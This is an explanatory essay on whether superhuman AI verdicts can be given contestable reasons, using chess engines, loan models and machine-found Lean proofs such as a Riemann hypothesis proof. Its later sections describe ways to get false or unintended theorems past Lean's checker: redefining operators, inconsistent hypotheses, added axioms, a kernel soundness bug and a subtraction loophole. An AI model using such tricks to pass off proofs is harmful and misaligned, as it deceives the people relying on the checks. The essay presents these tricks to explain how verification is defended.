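# Whether superhuman verdicts can be given reasons that humans can contest

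## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence systems now settle some questions that no person could settle alone. They find proofs of conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and they play Go and chess far better than any human champion. People who use such a system have to decide what to do with an answer from something more capable than they are.

How hard it is to decide whether to accept a superhuman answer depends on the answer. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding a lock's combination takes thousands of attempts, for example, but trying a suggested one takes seconds. Others have no quick check, but a person who studies them, perhaps with help, can come to understand the reasons for them. People can only take the rest on trust, because the system has usually been right before. The question is which superhuman answers come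 with reasons that people can examine and dispute, and which come only with the system's record of being right.

### Verdicts, reasons and causes

A *verdict* is a judgement that a system delivers on a question, such as "this move is best" or "this theorem is true". A verdict is *superhuman* when it comes from a system more reliable on that kind of question than any person working without it. (A grandmaster with a chess program open on the desk also plays superhuman chess, which is why the definition needs its last three words.)

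Superhuman verdicts can be wrong. AlphaGo, a Go program, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in March 2016. It lost the fourth game after a move by Lee that, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. In chess, the gap between engines and humans is now too wide to measure properly. According to the FAQ for Stockfish, the leading chess engine, rating it on the human scale would require a person to play it long enough to collect a handful of draws and wins.

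A *reason* for a verdict is a consideration that counts in favour of its being correct, while the *cause* of a verdict is the process that produced it. Much of the confusion about explaining machines comes from treating them as the same thing.

Suppose a chess engine recommends moving a knight to a square where it attacks the enemy king and a rook at once. The cause of the recommendation was arithmetic. A processor multiplied and added the numbers in a network for a great many positions, and this move ranked first. The reason for the move, if there is one, is on the board. The opponent has to get the king out of check, and then the knight takes the rook. Somebody can dispute this reason by pointing out, for example, that the enemy queen guards the square and can capture the knight. If that is true, the reason fails, even though the arithmetic is unchanged. The double attack would also be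 just as good a reason for the move if a coin toss had picked it.

The difference between a reason for a move and the cause of it seldom shows with human players, because a player who says "I saw the double attack" gives a reason and also reports, truthfully or not, what led to the choice. With a chess engine, the two are completely separate. A programmer could print every number in the network and every step of the calculation. The printout would fully explain why the program produced the move, but a player would learn nothing from it about why the move is good. A commentator may also find an excellent reason for the move that played no part in the program's calculation.

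A chess engine's record is an awkward case for this definition. Thousands of wins do count in favour of the engine's next move, so the record is a reason of a sort. But it is the same reason for every move the engine picks, including the bad ones, and it doesn't explain any particular move. A player who doubts a move can use the record only to question the engine's reliability in general. A reason that people can contest has to meet further conditions.

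### How a game program reaches a verdict

Most of the closely studied examples of superhuman verdicts come from Go and chess programs. These programs usually have one part that proposes moves, another that scores positions, and a search that looks ahead and corrects both.

AlphaGo used two neural networks. A neural network is a very large formula whose internal numbers, called parameters, start out random, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit the examples. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a "policy network" to select moves and a "value network" to evaluate positions, first on games between human experts and then on games the program played against itself. Without looking ahead, the networks played about as well as the best earlier programs of one common type, which simulated thousands of random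 games. The full program also searched ahead. According to Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, it considered only the most promising paths and chose the move among them that was most likely to win.

Its successors merged the two networks. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues write the network of their program AlphaZero as

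$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

*s* is the position on the board and θ stands for the parameters. The output **p** is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and *v* is the network's prediction of the result from this position, with a loss scored as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1.

These numbers are first guesses, and the search revises them. It runs many simulations, each following one path of possible moves from the current position. At every step it chooses a move with few visits, a high probability from the network and a high average score. When the path reaches a new position, the network scores that position and assigns probabilities to the moves available there. The search then adds one visit to each move on the path and updates the move's average with the new score.

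Suppose the first position the search reaches through an unlikely-looking move scores only 0.2. Two more simulations through the same move reach positions that score 0.6 and 0.7. The move's average score is now 0.5, so later simulations will take it more often. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that came between AlphaGo and AlphaZero, ran 1,600 simulations and then played the move with the most visits, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The program's choice can therefore differ from the one its network first favoured. Training then changes the parameters so that the network's probabilities come closer to the choices the search made, and its scores come closer to the results of the games.

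Stockfish searches differently, by trying its own moves, then the opponent's replies, and giving each resulting position a score, which chess players call an *evaluation*. It picks the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's best reply, then repeats the search one half-move deeper. When Silver and colleagues matched AlphaZero against Stockfish in 2017, Stockfish's scores came from a largely handmade formula that multiplied features such as material, pawn structure and king safety by weights and added up the results. A player could at least see from the formula how much an exposed king lowered the score. A neural network has since replaced the formula. The Stockfish developers report using hundreds of billions of positions to train the September 2026 version, and none of the network's parameters is labelled as representing a feature such as king safety.

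No person could retrace a chess program's search. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero searched 80 thousand chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. A person looking at one position a second, without sleeping, would need 22 hours to go through one second of AlphaZero's search and more than two years to go through one second of Stockfish's.

These searches are large, but they leave out most of the game. The Stockfish FAQ says that an earlier version "just throws away 90%+ of the moves" to look further along the rest, and that it therefore misses some short checkmates that an exhaustive search would have found sooner. Unless the engine has found a forced win, its evaluation is an estimate. The developers have set the scale so that +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. The user gets that number and a best move, usually with the sequence of moves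 and replies that the engine expects to follow. Websites add labels such as "brilliant" or "blunder" afterwards.

### What a proof assistant does

Mathematics has proof assistants, which have no equivalent in most of chess. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, a kind of code precise enough for a computer to apply the rules of logic to it. The most widely used is Lean, which dates from 2013. A human or machine writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's language. A core program called the kernel then checks the proof and accepts it only if the theorem follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems the proof uses.

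Lecture notes from MIT describe the design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms". Nobody has to trust whoever or whatever found the proof, and checking it doesn't require the skill needed to find it. Checking can also be quick. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) that one independently written checker took 27 minutes and 42 seconds to accept an entire machine-found proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

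Lean's reference manual separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem statement means. The kernel checks only the first. It will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so people still have to compare the statement in code with the theorem they had in mind. Acceptance also does not show that a result is worth having. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), points out that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

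### Delegating to an abler system

The question matters mainly because people hand decisions over to superhuman systems. A system's *principal* is the person or body it acts for. A system has *answerability* when it must account for its verdicts to someone who can question them and act on the reply, for instance by overruling the verdict or taking the decision away from the system. People disagree about whether this account must contain reasons or whether a record of results is enough.

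Suppose a city asks a system whether to close a bridge, and the system advises closing it, saying that a crack in the third pier widens under load. The city can send an engineer to look. If the crack is only in the paint, the city can keep the bridge open without giving up on the system. But if the system gives no reason, and the city knows only that the system has been right 97 times in 100, it can't tell whether this verdict is one of the errors. In practice it has to either accept every verdict, including the wrong ones, or refuse them all and lose the help of a system that is right far more often than its own staff.

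A principal may also need to object to a verdict that contains no error. Silver and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero was built to maximise its probability of winning. Because the margin of victory doesn't affect that probability, such a program will give up a likely win by twenty points for a nearly certain win by one and a half. That is sensible for anyone who only wants to win, but an owner who had bet on a large margin would have good grounds to complain once they learned the purpose of the move. Without that reason, the owner sees a weak-looking move from a player with a superb record and will probably defer to it.

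It is often reasonable to take a verdict on trust. Patients trust surgeons, and mathematicians trust one another. The Simons Foundation's article describes a "trust bottleneck", in which no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on. But the patient can ask for a second surgeon, and the mathematician knows that some colleague could go through the proof, so somebody could dispute the verdict even if the person relying on it could not. There may be nobody who could dispute a superhuman verdict.

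Three cases show how much the answer can vary. In November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code with no accompanying paper, as Maier (2026) recounts in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to professional commentators, but it helped AlphaGo win. Chess players consult engine evaluations every day that no human player is strong enough to overrule.

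## What makes a reason contestable

In the bridge example, the city could dispute the system's reason by sending an engineer to look at the cracked pier. A contestable reason has to meet five conditions, and this one meets them all. Small changes to the example show what goes wrong when a reason fails only one of them.

1. *The person can understand the reason.* Suppose the system advises closure because an index it computes from vibration readings is above 3. An inspector could read the sensors again and get an index of 2, and the system would withdraw its advice. But nobody in the city knows what the index measures, so nobody can argue that a bridge with an index above 3 is safe.
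2. *The reason bears on whether the verdict is correct.* Suppose the system advises closure because the mayor asked for extra caution this month. Everyone understands this, and the advice would change if the mayor had made no such request. It has nothing to do with whether the bridge will hold.
3. *The reason is faithful, meaning that the verdict in fact rests on it.* Suppose the system reports the crack but reached its verdict from signs that the river is washing away the foundations. The engineer finds only cracked paint, the city reopens the bridge, and the foundations keep washing away.
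4. *The person could find something that would defeat the reason.* Suppose a sensor sealed inside the pier recorded the steel slipping and then failed. If the reading was false, the bridge is safe, but nobody can look without demolishing the pier.
5. *Defeating the reason would change the verdict or its standing.* Suppose the engineer proves that the crack is only in the paint, but the system accepts no corrections and city rules keep a bridge shut for a year after any advice to close it. The city wins the argument and the bridge stays shut.

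A chess engine's winning record fails on faithfulness, because the engine did not pick its move on the strength of past wins.

The *standing* of a verdict is the weight it carries with the people who act on it. A verdict can keep its standing even when one of its reasons proves wrong. If the crack cited as a reason for closing the bridge is harmless but the foundations are washing away, the bridge should stay closed. The bad reason is still worth disputing, because the same faulty reasoning may recur in a verdict on another bridge. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) mentions revising a model that gives "a correct output based on incorrect reasoning". *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) distinguishes local contestability, where a user corrects one case, from global contestability, where the correction carries over to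 later cases.

Designers can build part of the link between reason and verdict into a system. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) describes a system that gives each argument for or against a claim a numerical strength, then combines the strengths by a fixed rule. Under this rule, strengthening an argument for the claim can never lower the claim's final score, and strengthening an argument against it can never raise the score. This property does not guarantee that a successful challenge has any effect on the score, because a score that never moved would also satisfy it.

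### What it takes to overturn a decision

Most research on contesting machine decisions deals with loans, hiring and prisons, where the machine need not be superhuman, but its precise terms also apply to superhuman verdicts. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines correctness by the decision maker's own goal. For a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay, a decision is *normatively correct* if the bank lends to an applicant who would repay or refuses one who would not. The paper leaves aside whether the bank's goal is a good one.

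The bank can't see the future, so it looks at features such as income and debts, which the authors write as *x*. It also chooses a threshold τ for how likely repayment must be. The *epistemically correct* decision is the one that the features warrant:

$$d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (lend)} & \text{if } p(x) > \tau \\ 0 \text{ (refuse)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the true probability that someone with features *x* repays. The bank doesn't know this probability, but it has a model's estimate, *p̂*, and a record of the features, *x̃*, which may contain mistakes. In practice, it lends if *p̂*(*x̃*) is above the threshold τ.

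A decision can be correct given the available evidence and still turn out wrong, as when a lender approves a borrower with excellent prospects who then loses her job and defaults. Any threshold for approval will allow some errors of this kind, and choosing how many to allow is an ethical decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues rank four kinds of complaint about a bank's decision by how strongly they support reversing it. The strongest is that the decision is wrong about what the person will actually do, and the second is that it is wrong about what the person's features warrant. A much weaker complaint is that the bank's model makes a wrong decision about somebody with similar features. The weakest is that the model's probability estimate is off for somebody similar, which may not affect any decision.

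They argue that the usual tools for explaining a model reach only the two weaker levels. A *counterfactual explanation* gives a small change in the person's data that would have flipped the decision. *LIME* fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around the case to show which features push the estimate up or down. *Anchors* looks for conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision about similar cases. Each can reveal behaviour that looks absurd. In a German credit dataset, they found that a model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382.

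An artificial example from the same paper shows why this does not prove that the refusal was wrong. Applicants have one feature, a number *x* between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repaying. The threshold for a loan is 0.5. A faulty model estimates the probability as 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2*x* otherwise. An applicant with *x* = 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused. She learns that an applicant with *x* = 0.26 got an estimate of 0.52 and a loan. She is right that the bank should have treated two such similar people alike, but it should have refused them both, because each has a true probability of repaying below 0.5.

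The same example counts against LIME. At *x* = 0.6 the model's estimate falls as *x* rises, when it should increase, and LIME would reveal this error. Yet the model correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7.

The argument is less convincing for Anchors. Suppose a loan officer knows that applicants with enough savings should get a loan, and an Anchor shows that the model refuses a group that includes some of them. Freiesleben and colleagues again conclude only that there is an error somewhere nearby. But if the officer's rule is correct and this applicant meets it, the bank was wrong to refuse her. Their counterexample avoids this problem by using a person whom the rule does not cover. Still, the Anchor adds little, because an applicant with a refusal letter and a correct rule that says she should have the loan can already show that the refusal was wrong.

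### Three kinds of evidence that can succeed

Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: disagreement among equally good models, mistakes in the recorded data, and relevant facts missing from the model.

Many models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular person, which the field calls *predictive multiplicity*. Suppose a bank could have used any of 100 such models, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve her. Either the 70 or the 30 must be wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats an earlier phrase for the lender's position, a "crisis of justifiability".

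This minimum is the smaller of the two shares, so it can never exceed 50%. It therefore can't show by itself that a refusal was probably wrong, and whether it should lead to a reversal depends on who gets the benefit of the doubt. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, would give it to the prisoner. They studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending, and built 78 alternative models of similar accuracy. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the people released in 2019, and the disagreements were mostly about people near the threshold.

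Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of 78 models produces, which they call a "built-in appeal". Compared with the single models they started from, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly marked as future reoffenders from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of actual reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. The 78 models also weighted the features quite differently, so even when they all reach the same verdict about a prisoner, they may not share a reason for it, and refuting one model's reason may not refute the others'.

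Mistakes in the data make a cleaner case. Suppose that for an applicant with Maria's debts and job history, a bank's model estimates the probability of repayment as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.06 \times \text{income} \,-\, 1.1)}}$$

with income in thousands of euros a year, and that the bank lends when the estimate is above 0.80. Maria earns €43,000, but a clerk swapped the digits and typed 34,000.

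| | Income in the formula | 0.06 × income − 1.1 | Estimated probability of repayment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 34 | 0.94 | 0.72 | Refuse |
| Corrected | 43 | 1.48 | 0.81 | Lend |

A payslip is enough to defeat the reason for the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general rule: if the model decides correctly when its data are accurate, and the true data would have produced a different decision, then the decision it made was epistemically incorrect. The bank could resist only by doubting its own model. (The loan might still go bad, since the model gives Maria a 19% chance of defaulting.)

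The remaining kind of evidence is a fact that the model had no way to take into account. A school's software might flag a student's essay as machine-written, and the student might then produce dated drafts and handwritten notes. The software may have judged correctly from the essay alone, but the school now has more evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues call this *overruling evidence* and offer a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, if the probabilities are right. As they state it, the proof counts both kinds of mistake equally, which suits a threshold of 0.5. A bank with a threshold of 0.80 in effect treats a default as four times as bad as turning away a good borrower, so the result holds for that bank only if defaults are given four times the weight.

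Overruling evidence is the hardest of the three to use. The school has no formula for how much the drafts should count, so the student has to argue for their importance and the two sides end up negotiating.

### Evidence that should start a review

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving people information on which they can base a demand that a decision be revoked, reviewed or rerun. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review. It does not have to prove the error, which people can seldom do when they first contest a decision.

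Huang and Grote distinguish contesting a decision from two other things people want from explanations. *Justification* concerns whether anyone should use the model at all. It depends on the model's overall record and fairness, and the developers and the institution have to provide it. *Recourse* is advice about how to get a better decision next time, and it assumes the present decision is correct. The bank offers Maria justification if it tells her that its model is right about 95% of borrowers, and recourse if it tells her to clear her car loan and reapply. She already qualifies today, so she needs neither. An explanation can serve any of these purposes, but some information that helps people contest a decision, such as how uncertain the model was, doesn't explain the decision.

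Huang and Grote argue that counterfactual explanations can help people contest a decision, but only if they get the right one. Suppose a bank refuses Maria a loan because a typing mistake lowered her recorded income. If the bank tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of €41,500, she will spot the error at once, because she earns more than that. If it tells her that she would have got the loan without her car debt, that may be equally true, but she will learn nothing about the mistake. Huang and Grote's own example is a mortgage applicant whose debt-to-income ratio is wrong in the bank's files. They add that the bank could more easily have asked the applicant to check the files.

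An institution that wants to avoid challenges can also choose which counterfactuals to reveal. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put several questions of their own to the model. Several are necessary because a model might reject a woman who isn't white, still reject her if only one of those traits were different, but accept her if both were. With ten suspect traits there are 1,023 combinations to try. There has to be a limit, though, because unlimited questions would let outsiders reconstruct the model or extract private data. Huang and Grote also suggest case workers who know the law and the model, because a person may not realise which facts about their own life matter.

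The two papers agree more in their recommendations than in their theories. Like Huang and Grote, Freiesleben and colleagues want people to see their own data and try other values in the model. But Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should overturn a decision, and the odd refusal of the applicant who asked for 1,344 isn't enough to do that. It might well be enough for Huang and Grote, who require only a reason to look at the decision again.

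They also make different assumptions about the people involved. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly consider a bank that wants to find its own mistakes, while Huang and Grote expect the institution and the individual to have opposing interests. Freiesleben and colleagues set discrimination aside to concentrate on errors of belief. Huang and Grote think counterfactuals work best in cases of discrimination, where "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can be sufficient by itself, even if race wasn't the main factor. Laws that give people a right to contest automated decisions leave much of this open.

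### When the system is the better judge

Maria is surely worse than the bank's model at forecasting loan defaults, but this didn't matter because she was disputing a number that she knew and the bank had got wrong. Being worse than the system matters much more when a person accepts the data but disputes the system's conclusion.

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes how people usually get from an explanation to an objection. One hospital model had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can see that something is wrong. Another model, trained to tell wolves from huskies, relied mainly on whether there was snow in the picture. In both cases the explanation only reveals what rule the model follows, and people judge that rule by their own sense of how the world works.

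Selbst and Barocas don't think intuition is a reliable enough test of a model's rules. People who rely on it can reject a sound rule because it is unfamiliar, or accept a false one because it fits a good story. They admit that while writing about the wolves and huskies, they disagreed about which animal was in the snow until they looked it up. The story was convincing either way. They also ask what a doctor should do if the hospital model had linked survival to skin cancer instead of asthma. No obvious story supports that link or rules it out. Yet much of the value of machine learning comes from finding patterns that people would not have thought of.

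The problem is acute with a superhuman system, because the more accurate a system is, the less a clash with human intuition counts against its verdict. Suppose a system answers 97% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an expert answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on about 22% of the questions, and the system is wrong in only 11% of those disagreements. That is well above its usual error rate of 3%, so disagreement is a fair reason to take a second look, but a bad reason to overrule the system. If the system improves to 99.9%, it is wrong in only one disagreement in 250, and even a second look becomes hard to justify unless a lot is at stake.

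Some philosophers conclude that people should let the better judge's verdict replace their own reasons entirely, since mixing in the opinion of a worse judge lowers accuracy. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects this and treats the verdict as strong evidence to weigh along with everything else a person knows. Lange would normally defer to a system with a proven advantage but lists four grounds for holding back:

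- The question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees.
- The person has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

A person can have any of these grounds without being the better judge. Huang and Grote give an example of the last. A health model predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegans often lack iron. Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and his problem is too much iron. He could not have built the model or matched its average accuracy, but he knows that its reason does not apply to him.

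The asthma example is similar. Doctors' surprise at the rule showed them where to look, but it was a fact missing from the model that established the danger. Asthma patients monitored their breathing and went to hospital sooner, and hospitals treated them faster because of their higher risk. They survived because of this care, and they would have lost it if a hospital had used the model to send them home.

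People also misuse this kind of objection. The psychologist Robyn Dawes and colleagues discussed a formula that predicts whether somebody will go to the cinema but doesn't account for the person's broken leg. Someone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. But CogSci Summaries quotes their warning that clinicians who decide for themselves when to do so "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'", and do better overall by sticking to the formula. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a similar problem among judges. Some outperform the algorithm's recommendations, and adding more information to a statistical model made it better at predicting their decisions, which suggests that they were using that information well. Judges who do worse than the algorithm are more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct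 before trial.

An extra fact is therefore grounds for contesting a verdict only if it is new to the system and somebody confirms that it is true and shows that it bears on the verdict. Checking whether the fact is new is easy for a loan model with twenty inputs, because anyone can read the list. It is much harder for a general-purpose system trained on most of the internet and given the applicant's file. Lange notes that users tend to assume a successful system has already taken their reasons into account. Letting them add the fact and ask again partly helps, since they can at least see whether the verdict changes.

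Correcting the facts does not fix a mistake in how the system reasons from them, and some superhuman verdicts leave hardly any facts to correct. A chess engine and its user see the same board, so the user has no missing fact to supply. In mathematics, people still have one advantage over the machine because they know which theorem they wanted to prove.

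## How machine-found proofs are checked

A formal proof gives people the best chance of questioning a superhuman verdict. It is a *certificate*, meaning evidence that lets a checker confirm a verdict with far less work than it took to find. Anyone with a large enough computer can run the checker, but people still have to make sure the theorem is the one they wanted.

### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

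The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which turns one complex number (a number with a real part and an imaginary part) into another. The function equals zero at every negative even number, and mathematicians call these the trivial zeros. It also equals zero at infinitely many other points, and the hypothesis is that all of these have a real part of ½. The positions of these other zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread.

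On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of the same claim for the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. The proof was released without a paper and consists of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. That day, Tao (2026) ranked it as the least "digested" of three results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The other two were AI-assisted results about fluids.

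By the following afternoon, the Lean and Mathlib communities had declared their "full confidence" in the proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026).

The communities organised their declaration around four questions from Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London. Buzzard had published them eight days before the release, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), as tests for any Lean code that an AI has written:

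1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a fault in the checker?

### Is it the right theorem?

Only people can answer the first question. Buzzard illustrates it with a short formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all } a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

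ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which start at 0 in Lean. The statement is false because the two sides are equal when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0 and *n* is 3. Fermat was talking about positive numbers, so requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be above zero fixes it. Lean will compile the faulty version without an error because a statement can be well-formed without being true.

This mistake would do little damage, because nobody can prove a false theorem and the attempt would fail. It is worse when a wrong clause makes the theorem easier. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built such a case on purpose from Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A correct formal version would require primes *p* and *q* with *p* + *q* = *n*. The faulty version in effect requires

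$$p + q - n = 0$$

In school arithmetic, the two are the same. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, because there are no negative natural numbers to go to. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the faulty version for every even number from 6 upwards:

| Even number *n* | 3 + 3 − *n* in ordinary arithmetic | 3 + 3 − *n* in Lean's natural numbers | Is 3 + 3 equal to *n*? |
|---|---|---|---|
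| 6 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 8 | −2 | 0 | No |
| 20 | −14 | 0 | No |

The faulty formal statement turns one of the oldest open problems in mathematics into an easy problem. Six checking programs correctly accepted Karazoupis's proof, because it is a valid proof of that statement. To object successfully, a person only has to name a case where the formal statement and the intended theorem disagree, such as the number 20, and anyone can confirm the disagreement by hand.

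The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was in good shape before Alpöge's proof existed. It belongs to Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had already gone over it. In ordinary notation, it is that for every complex number *s*,

$$\zeta(s) = 0, \quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\}, \quad s \neq 1 \quad \Rightarrow \quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* lets readers remove the clauses one at a time. Without the clause about negative even numbers, the hypothesis becomes false because *s* = −2 is a counterexample.

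When David Loeffler first announced a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, it lacked the clause *s* ≠ 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem at 1. The zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's construction assigns one. If that value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the clause changes nothing. But the exchange shows that people can dispute a formal statement years before anyone has a proof of it.

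A person has to read only about twenty of the 17 million lines, although their wording depends on definitions deeper in Mathlib. Three of the release's five theorems, those on Dirichlet L-functions, use statements that came with it and that fewer people had examined beforehand. According to Artificial Wasteland, two of the three would be false if a single "less than" sign became "less than or equal to".

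Many theorems need far more reading. Buzzard cites a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

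Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom managed to prove it. If somebody had defined one of the exceptional groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and therefore unprovable. But this argument works only for mistakes that make a theorem false. A definition loose enough to include every group would make the theorem easy to prove, as Karazoupis's subtraction did for Goldbach.

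### Does the code prove it?

The second question needs only a computer, though it may have to be a big one. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. (He had put the code in a sandbox first, since AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.)

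Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files had compiled without an error by the afternoon of the release. Dozens of other people soon reported the same. A successful objection here would be an error message that others could reproduce on their own machines.

Code can also compile and prove something other than what it displays. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) shows this in two lines. The first redefines the plus sign on natural numbers to mean multiplication, a change that would be hard to spot among 17 million lines. The second proves that 1 + 0 = 0, which is true under the new definition because 1 times 0 is 0. Lean accepts the proof and prints the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0".

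Another way to cheat, which Rute (2025) mentioned in a later discussion, is to put inconsistent variables before the theorem. If a file starts by assuming that some number is both even and odd, any statement can be proved. The most direct method is to add an axiom, which could be the Riemann hypothesis itself, because Lean accepts axioms without proof.

A program called Comparator is meant to catch all this. The user supplies a short challenge file containing the theorem they want proved, with a placeholder where the proof should go. They also list the axioms they will allow, according to Lean's documentation. Comparator then tests whether the submitted code proves the same theorem, with the same definitions, from those axioms alone.

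For the Riemann proof, the community wrote a challenge file that used only Mathlib. Comparator and a second, independent tool both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Sutherland found that it depended only on the three axioms that Lean users normally accept. An objector would have to find a fourth axiom or a symbol whose meaning had changed. Comparator would not catch the mistake in Karazoupis's version of Goldbach, because the challenge file itself contains it.

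### Can a proof fool the checker?

Buzzard's last question was topical because Lean's kernel had accepted a false proof that summer. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean, also accepted the disproof.

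de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. Lean gives every object a type, such as "natural number", and the kernel is supposed to reject any step that uses an object of the wrong type. In one unusual kind of definition, the kernel dropped some of the parameters before checking them, and a proof could hide an object of the wrong type there. From this, it was possible to prove a contradiction, and a contradiction implies every statement, true or false.

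On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false disproof to a small proof of a plain contradiction and reported it. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues released a fix an hour later. Gopinathan's proof is a good model of a successful objection to a checker, because people could understand that a program which accepts a contradiction is broken without knowing anything about the Collatz conjecture.

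Nanoda's failure to catch the problem is more troubling, since an independent checker is meant to have different faults from Lean's kernel. Nanoda did check the place that the kernel skipped, but an old version had its own, unrelated bug, and the false proof used both flaws. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before Gopinathan's report.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compares the independent checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere, but that also fails to start when the first one breaks down. He knew of no case where such a checker had caught an unsound proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, would have caught them all. Nobody had used those mistakes to pass off a false theorem,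 so Paulson's claim about actual proofs still holds, but they show that two checkers stop more errors than one.

Lean's developers have since built checkers that come with proofs of their own reliability. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Joachim Breitner's supervision. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude also proved that whatever con-leche accepts is consistent, provided that ordinary set theory is. This is slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked that proof. A correct algorithm can also go wrong if the software that turns it into a running program has a bug. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and verify the translation, so that such a bug would have to occur in both languages to go unnoticed.

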